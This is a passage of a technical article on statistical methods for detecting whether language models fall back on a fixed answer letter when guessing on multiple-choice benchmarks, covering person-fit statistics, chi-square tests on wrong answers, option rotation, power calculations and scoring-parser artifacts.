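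Chance also accounts for some of the flags at higher ability. The 71 models and 11 topics give 781 values of Zh, and about 20 of them would fall below −1.96 if they followed a normal distribution.

Finally, one test can measure several skills. The same study found that Kimi K2 beat GPT-5 on communication questions but was much weaker on the respiratory and renal systems. When an evaluator combines the topics, a model like this passes hard questions in its strong areas and misses easy ones in its weak areas. Fitting each topic separately reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the study kept questions that shared as little as 9% of their variance with the rest of their topic.

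Luo and colleagues used one prompt format and don't report which letters the models chose. Rewording the questions would test their explanation, and counting the letters chosen would show whether any of the 35 models favored certain letters. Refitting the data with a guessing floor would show how many of the flags remain, without requiring new answers.

### Why person fit misses Model C

Suppose the 160 items that Models U and C can answer are the easiest of the 400. Neither model makes a Guttman error involving those items. Each gets about 60 of the other 240 items right and 180 wrong, which gives 60 × 180 = 10,800 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the items whose correct answer is C are scattered randomly over the difficulty range, each model gets the harder item right in about half of these pairs, so its expected number of Guttman errors is about 5,400. lz, U3 and HT can't separate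 the models either, because their rows of right-or-wrong scores have the same distribution when correct answers are placed randomly.

A third model could answer all 400 items but answers C on 240 of them, chosen without regard to difficulty. It also gets 220 right on average. Its errors are as common among easy items as among hard ones, so about half of the 220 × 180 pairs, or 19,800, are Guttman errors. That is almost four times the count for Models U and C, and any of the statistics would flag it on a test with a wide range of difficulty. A model that guessed evenly on the same 240 items would have the same count, so person fit would show that the third model misses easy questions but not that it answers C.

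Model C can stand out on a particular test because of which 60 items it happens to get right. If they were the hardest of the 240, it would have 10,800 Guttman errors, and if they were the easiest, it would have none. A high count might lead an evaluator to check which letters the model chose, but the count would depend as much on the answer key as on the model's answering habit.

An evaluator can calculate lz from the probability of each chosen option, as estimated by an option-level model, but this is only of limited help. If all four options of an item are equally attractive to a respondent who doesn't know the answer, each has a probability of 25%. The log-likelihood is then the same whatever the respondent picks, so it doesn't distinguish 240 answers of C from an even spread across the options.

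When the options differ in attractiveness, this version of lz responds to how often a model picks each kind of text, rather than to a fixed answering strategy. Suppose respondents of the same ability choose the correct answer 25% of the time and the three distractors 45%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the option texts are placed in random order. Model C picks each kind of text equally often because it ignores them all. Over 240 items, its expected lz is about −8.5, far below the cut-off. Model U also picks each kind of text equally often, so its expected lz is the same.

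### Testing one named fallback

lz asks only whether a row is improbable under the normal model, and so it has to react to every kind of departure. An evaluator who suspects a particular habit can do better by asking which of two models makes the answers more probable. In 1988 Levine and Drasgow developed this idea for mental tests under the name of optimal appropriateness measurement. It rests on a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the evaluator can state exactly how normal and aberrant respondents answer, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more of the aberrant ones than the ratio of the two likelihoods.

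Suppose the suspected habit is to choose C for 40% of guesses and each other letter for 20%, and the alternative is even guessing. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has a 40% chance of knowing each answer and guesses otherwise. If the correct answer is A, an even guesser wrongly answers C with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, and a model with the habit does so with probability 0.6 × 0.40 = 24%. The natural log of 24/15 is 0.47, so each such answer adds 0.47 in favor of the habit. The table gives the values for every kind of answer and applies them to the two invented models.

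| Correct answer | Model's answer | Even guessing | C habit | Log ratio | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 55% | 64% | +0.15 | 55 | 100 |
| C | Another letter | 45% | 36% | −0.22 | 45 | 0 |
| Not C | The correct letter | 55% | 52% | −0.06 | 165 | 120 |
| Not C | C | 15% | 24% | +0.47 | 45 | 180 |
| Not C | Another wrong letter | 30% | 24% | −0.22 | 90 | 0 |
| Total log ratio | | | | | −9.9 | +93.0 |

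Model U's total of −9.9 means that guessing evenly among the options makes its answers about 20,000 times as probable as the habit does. Model C's total overwhelmingly favours the habit, even though the habit specified in the test is much weaker than the model's real one. A model that chose C for 40% of its guesses would have an expected total of about +10.7. With the cut-off set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would detect such a model more than 99% of the time.

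The advantage depends on testing for the right habit. A model that falls back on A would get a negative total here, and the test would miss its habit. The description of normal answering also has to be right. If most of the tempting distractors are at C, a model misled by them will seem to have the habit, and the evaluator should replace the even 15% per wrong letter with each option's estimated attractiveness or rotate the options. A model with a constant preference for C would also get a positive total, so to identify a fallback the evaluator has to test it against that preference as well as against even guessing.

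### Item estimates from the wrong models

All these tests compare one model's answers with item estimates derived from other models, which may also have fixed answering strategies. If many weak models in a response matrix always guess A, items whose correct answer is A will look easier than they are. Another model that always guesses A will fit these estimates well, while a model that spreads its guesses evenly across the options will appear to fit poorly, because it will miss some items that look easy and pass some that look hard.

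*A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a simulation of such contamination. As the share of respondents who made no effort rose from 10% to 30%, the share of them that lz* detected fell from 96% to 76%. The paper's method sorts respondents into groups with a clustering program, estimates the item parameters from the group that seems to be trying, and then calculates lz* for everyone. It helped most when the careless respondents were careless on most of the test. Clustering of this kind often relies on response times, which mean little for language models. An evaluator could instead estimate the item parameters from models that showed no letter preference when the options were rotated.

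*An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* removes single answers instead of whole respondents. It drops a respondent's most surprising answers, re-estimates ability from the rest, and repeats until the list of dropped answers stops changing. In simulations, this improved detection and the control of false alarms. But with the 3PL, when more than 30% of respondents had cheated, some estimated discriminations became negative, which would mean that more able respondents did worse on those items.

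The shape of the item curve can also be wrong. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found that the wrong curve can greatly raise the false-alarm rate at particular levels of ability, especially very high or very low ones, even when the overall rate looks correct. Fitting a 2PL to multiple-choice answers is likely to cause this problem at low ability, where fallbacks also matter most.

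Most response matrices of language models are small by the standards of person-fit research. Chen and colleagues simulated at least 500 respondents, while the medical study had only 71 models. Those 71 are also not independent. They include two listings of GLM 4 32B, which scored 51.0% and 50.7% and showed the same 1.0-point rise between the two easiest tiers. Closely related models make the same mistakes, so each makes the other's pattern look more normal. A model with no related models in the table may look aberrant only because its strengths are unusual. Before treating a low lz as a sign of a fixed answering strategy, an evaluator can leave out the tested model and those related to it, re-estimate the item parameters, and check whether the model's lz is still low.

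## Deciding when a skewed answer pattern is evidence of a fallback

Few real models give the same letter every time they guess. Model H is a more realistic example. On the same 400-item test, it also answers 160 items correctly without guessing. On the other 240, it picks C half the time and A, B and D a sixth of the time each. It gets 60 of those right, so it scores 55%, like Models U and C. Of its 180 wrong answers, 90 are C, and A, B and D account for 30 each. An evaluator who finds counts like these has to ask whether chance, the answer key, tempting distractors or the scoring program could have produced them.

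### Testing the letters of wrong answers

| Letter | Right from knowledge | Right by guessing | Wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 90 | 160 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |

Most of Model H's right answers come from knowledge, so their letters only reflect the answer key. Some were guesses, but the evaluator can't tell which. All of the wrong answers were guesses, so their letters show the model's guessing habit without known answers mixed in.

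The usual test is chi-square, which compares each observed count *O* with the expected count *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*

With 180 errors and an even split, *E* is 45 for each letter. The excess at C contributes 45²/45 = 45, and each of the other letters contributes 15²/45 = 5, for a total of 60. There are 3 degrees of freedom, because the fourth count follows from the other three. Chance alone would give a value above 7.8 in 5% of cases and a value of at least 60 in fewer than one in a trillion.

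The same test on all 400 answers gives 48, and correct answers dilute the skew more as accuracy rises. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested the letters of all answers and found no significant deviation from an even split. For GPT-5, which missed about 12 of 1,037 five-option questions, the test could hardly have found a deviation. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the five letters and all 12 errors fell on C, chi-square would be only 0.9, well below the 9.5 needed for significance.

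### Allowing for the key

A wrong answer is never the correct letter, so a model that guesses evenly will wrongly choose a letter less often if that letter is often correct. If 40% of the correct answers are at C and 20% at each other letter, Model U wrongly chooses C about 36 times and each other letter about 48 times. If we expected its errors to be split evenly across the letters, it would seem to avoid C.

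The remedy is to divide each error evenly among the letters that would have been wrong on that item:

expected errors at letter *i* = (wrong answers on items whose key is not *i*)/(*K* − 1)

For Model H, this gives 50 expected wrong choices of C and 43.3 of each other letter, because the model seldom misses an item whose answer is C. Chi-square falls from 60 to 44, which is still far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

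Without this adjustment, an ordinary answer key can make a model seem to favor certain letters out of habit. The letter counts that Chauhan published have a chi-square of 10.5 against an even split, although much of the excess at D came from correct answers. The problem is worst on tests that language models wrote. Tang and colleagues examined keys so uneven that a model with every answer right would fail a test of whether all its answers were spread evenly across the letters.

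### Tempting distractors that share a position

Strong distractors also cluster by position in human tests. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Lions, Monsalve and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 8,800 five-option items from Chile's university entrance examinations. The most popular wrong option was most often at C and least often at E. Options that fewer than 5% of examinees chose showed the reverse pattern. The researchers suggest that item writers list distractors in the order they think of them, with the most plausible first, and that nobody reorders them afterwards.

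A distractor's strength was measured by how many examinees chose it, so a preference for C among examinees could have produced some of the pattern. But the pattern remained when a distractor counted as strongest only if it led the next one by at least five percentage points, which is more than an option's position usually adds. A smaller collection of tests from other countries showed a similar pattern. Examinees are known to favor middle options when they err, and this may therefore come partly from where the best distractors are.

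A rough calculation shows that distractor placement can easily imitate a weak letter habit. Suppose a model with no letter habit takes a four-option test with a balanced key, and half of its errors go to the strongest distractor, 30% to the next and 20% to the weakest. If the strongest is at C on half of the items where C is wrong, and the other two share C equally on the rest, 28% of the model's errors will be at C. To produce Model H's 50%, the strongest distractor would have to attract two thirds of the errors and be at C on every item where C is wrong.

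### Three baselines

An even split, adjusted for the key, needs only the saved answers, but it treats all distractors as equally tempting.

Comparing a model's errors with other models' errors on the same items accounts for distractors that attract most models. If 36% of the model's errors are C and the figure for the other models is 35%, the model's share is not unusual. But the comparison hides a letter preference that the other models share, and misconceptions specific to the tested model can still look like a letter preference.

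The third baseline is the same model with each item's options in a fresh random order. Every text is then equally likely to appear at every letter, so a model that chooses by content will give each letter a quarter of its answers on average, whichever texts it favors and however the test's author arranged the options. Only this comparison removes the confound by design, because it requires no estimate of how tempting each option is. It also counts right answers, so the evaluator doesn't need to adjust for the answer key. The evaluator can save money by repeating only the 180 missed items, on which Model H would again choose C about 90 times.

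A single shuffle leaves the correct answers somewhat unevenly spread across the letters by chance, but rotating the options through every position makes the spread even. As Ok and colleagues point out, Zheng and colleagues considered measuring bias by counting how often a model chooses each letter but decided against it because answer keys can be uneven, and balanced orders remove that objection.

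### How many errors the test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a habit of a given size. To detect a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of errors at one letter when chance gives *p*<sub>0</sub>, with 80% power at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)))/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]²

errors. The table gives the results for *p*<sub>0</sub> = 25%. The third column is for the chi-square test, which an evaluator needs if no particular letter was under suspicion beforehand. The last two columns show how long a test must be to yield the number of errors in the second column.

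| Share of errors at C | Errors needed, letter named in advance | Errors needed, any letter | Items needed at 55% accuracy | Items needed at 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | 33 | 58 | 1,300 |
| 40% | 71 | 91 | 158 | 3,550 |
| 35% | 157 | 205 | 349 | 7,850 |
| 30% | 610 | 818 | 1,356 | 30,500 |

About 26 errors are enough to distinguish a share of 50% from one of 25%, but distinguishing 30% from 25% takes about 600. The 180 errors on the invented test are enough to detect a share of 35% in most cases, but usually not a share of 30%.

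A model with 98% accuracy on 400 items makes only eight errors. Even a one-sided test would need five of the eight to be at C to find an excess there, and a model that falls back on C half the time would reach five in only 36% of cases. The fallback also can't have raised the score much, because eight errors suggest about 11 guesses, of which about three would be right by chance, adding about 0.7 percentage points.

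Pooling benchmarks gives the evaluator more errors to analyze. Ten such tests would give about 80, enough to detect a skew in which 40% of the errors fall on a letter the evaluator named in advance. The evaluator should calculate the expected counts separately for each benchmark, then add up the observed and expected counts for each letter. This works only if the benchmarks have the same number of options and all the answers come from one model.

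Option probabilities provide more information per item. When a model answers correctly with 90% confidence, the remaining 10% is divided among three wrong letters, so all 400 items contribute, not just eight. If the options are in random order, a consistently larger share for one letter shows a preference for it. But the model knows the answers to most of these items, so they mainly reveal a constant preference and might not show a habit that appears only when the model is guessing.

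### False alarms and repeated answers

An evaluator who tests 20 models separately on MMLU's 57 subjects runs 1,140 tests. At the 5% level, about 57 tests would be significant even if no model had a habit. The Holm–Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With 1,140 tests, the first comparison requires a chi-square of about 23 instead of 7.8. Pooling the subjects and testing each model once leaves 20 tests, each based on more of the model's wrong answers.

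*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) shows how much the correction can matter. Models watched a video and chose among candidate answers, and the researchers compared how often each model picked A with how often A was correct. The difference was significant in nine of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark before the correction, and in five after it. Four of those five came from one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, which picked A too often. In the fifth, a Qwen model picked A slightly too rarely. Accuracy and the excess of A seemed closely related across models, but the relationship was no longer significant without Phi-3.5-Vision.

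Repeated answers to the same item cause another kind of false alarm. Suppose a model's 180 errors split 60, 40, 40 and 40, for a chi-square of 6.7, which is not significant. If the evaluator asks every question five times and the model repeats itself exactly, the counts become 300, 200, 200 and 200, and chi-square rises to 33 without any new evidence. The strongest models came close to this on the LSAT questions, where they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

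Lee and Son's 30,000 answers per model came from only 30 misspelled sentences, and accuracy varied far more between sentences than between repeated trials of one sentence. A thousand shuffles can show how a model behaves on those 30 sentences, but not on Korean spelling in general. The evaluator can solve this by treating the item as the unit, either counting one answer per item or resampling whole items with all their repeated answers to calculate the uncertainty.

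### Letters that the scoring program supplied

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic answer extraction with human reading on replies from eight small models. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, text patterns failed to find an answer in 8.2% of replies on a corrected version of MMLU, and in 11.3% on its science and mathematics subjects. When the prompt prescribed an answer format, the failure rate was 0.6%.

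A scoring program that enters A for every missing answer can make such failures look like a fallback. On the invented test, 8.2% is about 33 replies. If Model U's replies fail at this rate regardless of difficulty, the program will record about 66 errors at A and 41 at each other letter, which gives a chi-square of 9.6. An evaluator would then report a significant preference for A, even though the model guesses evenly.

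Leaving the missing answers blank avoids this problem, but it can hide a real habit if answers to hard questions are missing most often. Using a second model to extract the answers can add that model's own habit. Molfese and colleagues tested two such extractors on replies that chose no option. The smaller one still returned a letter in up to 96.9% of cases, and 23.1% of those letters were correct, about what guessing would give. The larger one returned letters less often, but up to 89.9% of them were correct, which suggests that it was answering the questions itself.

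Comparing replies in different formats can help locate the source of a skew. Phi-3.5-Vision sometimes wrote "Answer:" and a letter, as the prompt requested, and sometimes only a letter. *Selecting or Solving?* found no significant excess of A among replies in the requested format in any of ten comparisons. Among the bare letters, the excess of A was between 6.7 and 32.4 percentage points in all eight comparisons where they occurred. All the replies ended normally, and a bare letter needs no interpretation, so the skew came from the model, not the parser.

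### From saved outputs to new runs

The cheapest checks use answers the evaluator already has. The table lists the checks in order, with the cost of each for Model H on the 400-item test.

| Check | New model calls | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of raw replies and count missing, default and extractor-supplied letters | None | A skew that the scoring program created |
| Compare the letters of wrong answers with key-adjusted counts | None | Chance and an uneven key |
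| Compare them with other models' wrong answers | None, if their letters are available | Distractors that tempt most models |
| Repeat the missed items in random order | 180 | Distractor placement of any kind |
| Run all items in four rotations | 1,600 | Even guessing and firm wrong beliefs, item by item |
| Group the rotated answers by difficulty | None | A habit that is equally strong on easy and hard items |

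If most of the excess at A disappears after the default letters are removed, the evaluator can stop, because those letters largely account for the skew. If the model made fewer than about 26 errors, a test of the letters it chose in those errors will probably miss even a strong habit, so the evaluator should first pool benchmarks or use probabilities.

Someone who notices many Cs in the saved answers and then tests for an excess of Cs in those same answers has used the data twice. Choosing the letter from the saved answers and testing it on the new run also avoids this problem.

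On a large benchmark, the rerun needs only a random sample of the missed items. On MMLU, about 600 would be enough to detect a 30% share. The sample has to be random because benchmark files often group items by subject. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, warns that administrative law accounts for 74% of the first 2,000 items in a file of Ukrainian judicial examination questions.

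### Does the skew grow with difficulty?

A skew that persists after reordering is real, but it might be the same on every item. The plot of letter choice against difficulty that separated Models C and U also works for Model H, but the trend is weaker. If Model H knows the same 75%, 35% and 10% of the easiest, middle and hardest thirds, option C's share of its answers rises from 31% to 41% and then 48%. With one answer per item, the difference between the easiest and hardest thirds has a standard error of about six points, so 400 items are just enough to show the trend.

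Wrong answers are less useful here. Model H guesses the same way whenever it doesn't know the answer, so half of its errors are choices of C in each third of the questions. An evaluator who looked only at errors would see no trend and might wrongly conclude that the preference for C was unrelated to difficulty.

A rising line doesn't rule out a constant preference, because a constant preference also has the most effect on close decisions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, position mattered mainly when the two options were almost equally attractive. A parser that fills in a default letter when it fails can also produce a rising line, if it fails more often on long replies to hard questions.

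### Does the skew change a score or a ranking?

Model H's fallback scores no better than random guessing when the answer key is balanced. If C were the correct answer to 40% of its unknown items, and each other letter to 20%, its score would rise by three percentage points.

Ovcharov measured this kind of gain by giving models only the answer options from the Ukrainian questions, then calculating what each model's letter frequencies alone would earn on the answer key. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, slightly above chance, but its letter frequencies alone would have earned 28.7%, because it answered A on 92% of the items and A was correct on 29%. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, and its letter frequencies alone would have earned only 25.0%.

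A further experiment placed the correct answer at each letter in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies add up to 100% no matter which letters it favors, because its accuracy at each letter is just the share of answers it gives that letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D, which shows a strong position habit, but its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was also using the content of the options.

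The same sum works on ordinary questions. If a model knows a share *k* of the items and otherwise uses a fixed fallback, its accuracies over *K* letters add up to 1 + (*K* − 1)*k*. For models U, C and H, the four accuracies add up to 220%, so *k* is 40% for each. Any differences between a model's four accuracies come from its fallback.

To test whether reordering changed a score, the evaluator should compare the two runs item by item. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one run got right and the other got wrong. If the underlying accuracy hasn't changed, each such item is equally likely to have been right in either run. This test is much more sensitive than one that treats the two accuracies as independent. In one of their comparisons, a drop of 0.79 percentage points in a compressed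 Llama model had a p-value of about 0.00002. Even so, by their formula, detecting a one-point drop with 80% power takes about 6,200 items if a tenth of the items change between right and wrong.

McNemar's test can't show that a habit is absent. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffling the options changed whether the two small models were right or wrong on 25% to 30% of the items, about equally in both directions. The paper interprets this as random answering. Model C would produce the same pattern on the invented test, because a shuffle would lose it about 45 lucky answers and gain it about 45 others. The small models' letter counts showed no significant skew, which is better evidence against a strong habit.

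A ranking can change even when the average score doesn't. Across the benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that 15.4% of model pairs changed places between rotations of the answer options. Dividing out each model's letter preference reduced the gap between its best and worst answer positions from 16.7 to 9.6 points on average, but the share of pairs that changed places stayed at 15.4%. Combining each order with its reverse, which makes answers change less often, reduced that share to 10.6%. Unstable answers therefore seem to affect rankings more than letter preferences do. An evaluator who suspects that a fallback put one model ahead of another should score both in every rotation and check whether their ranking changes.
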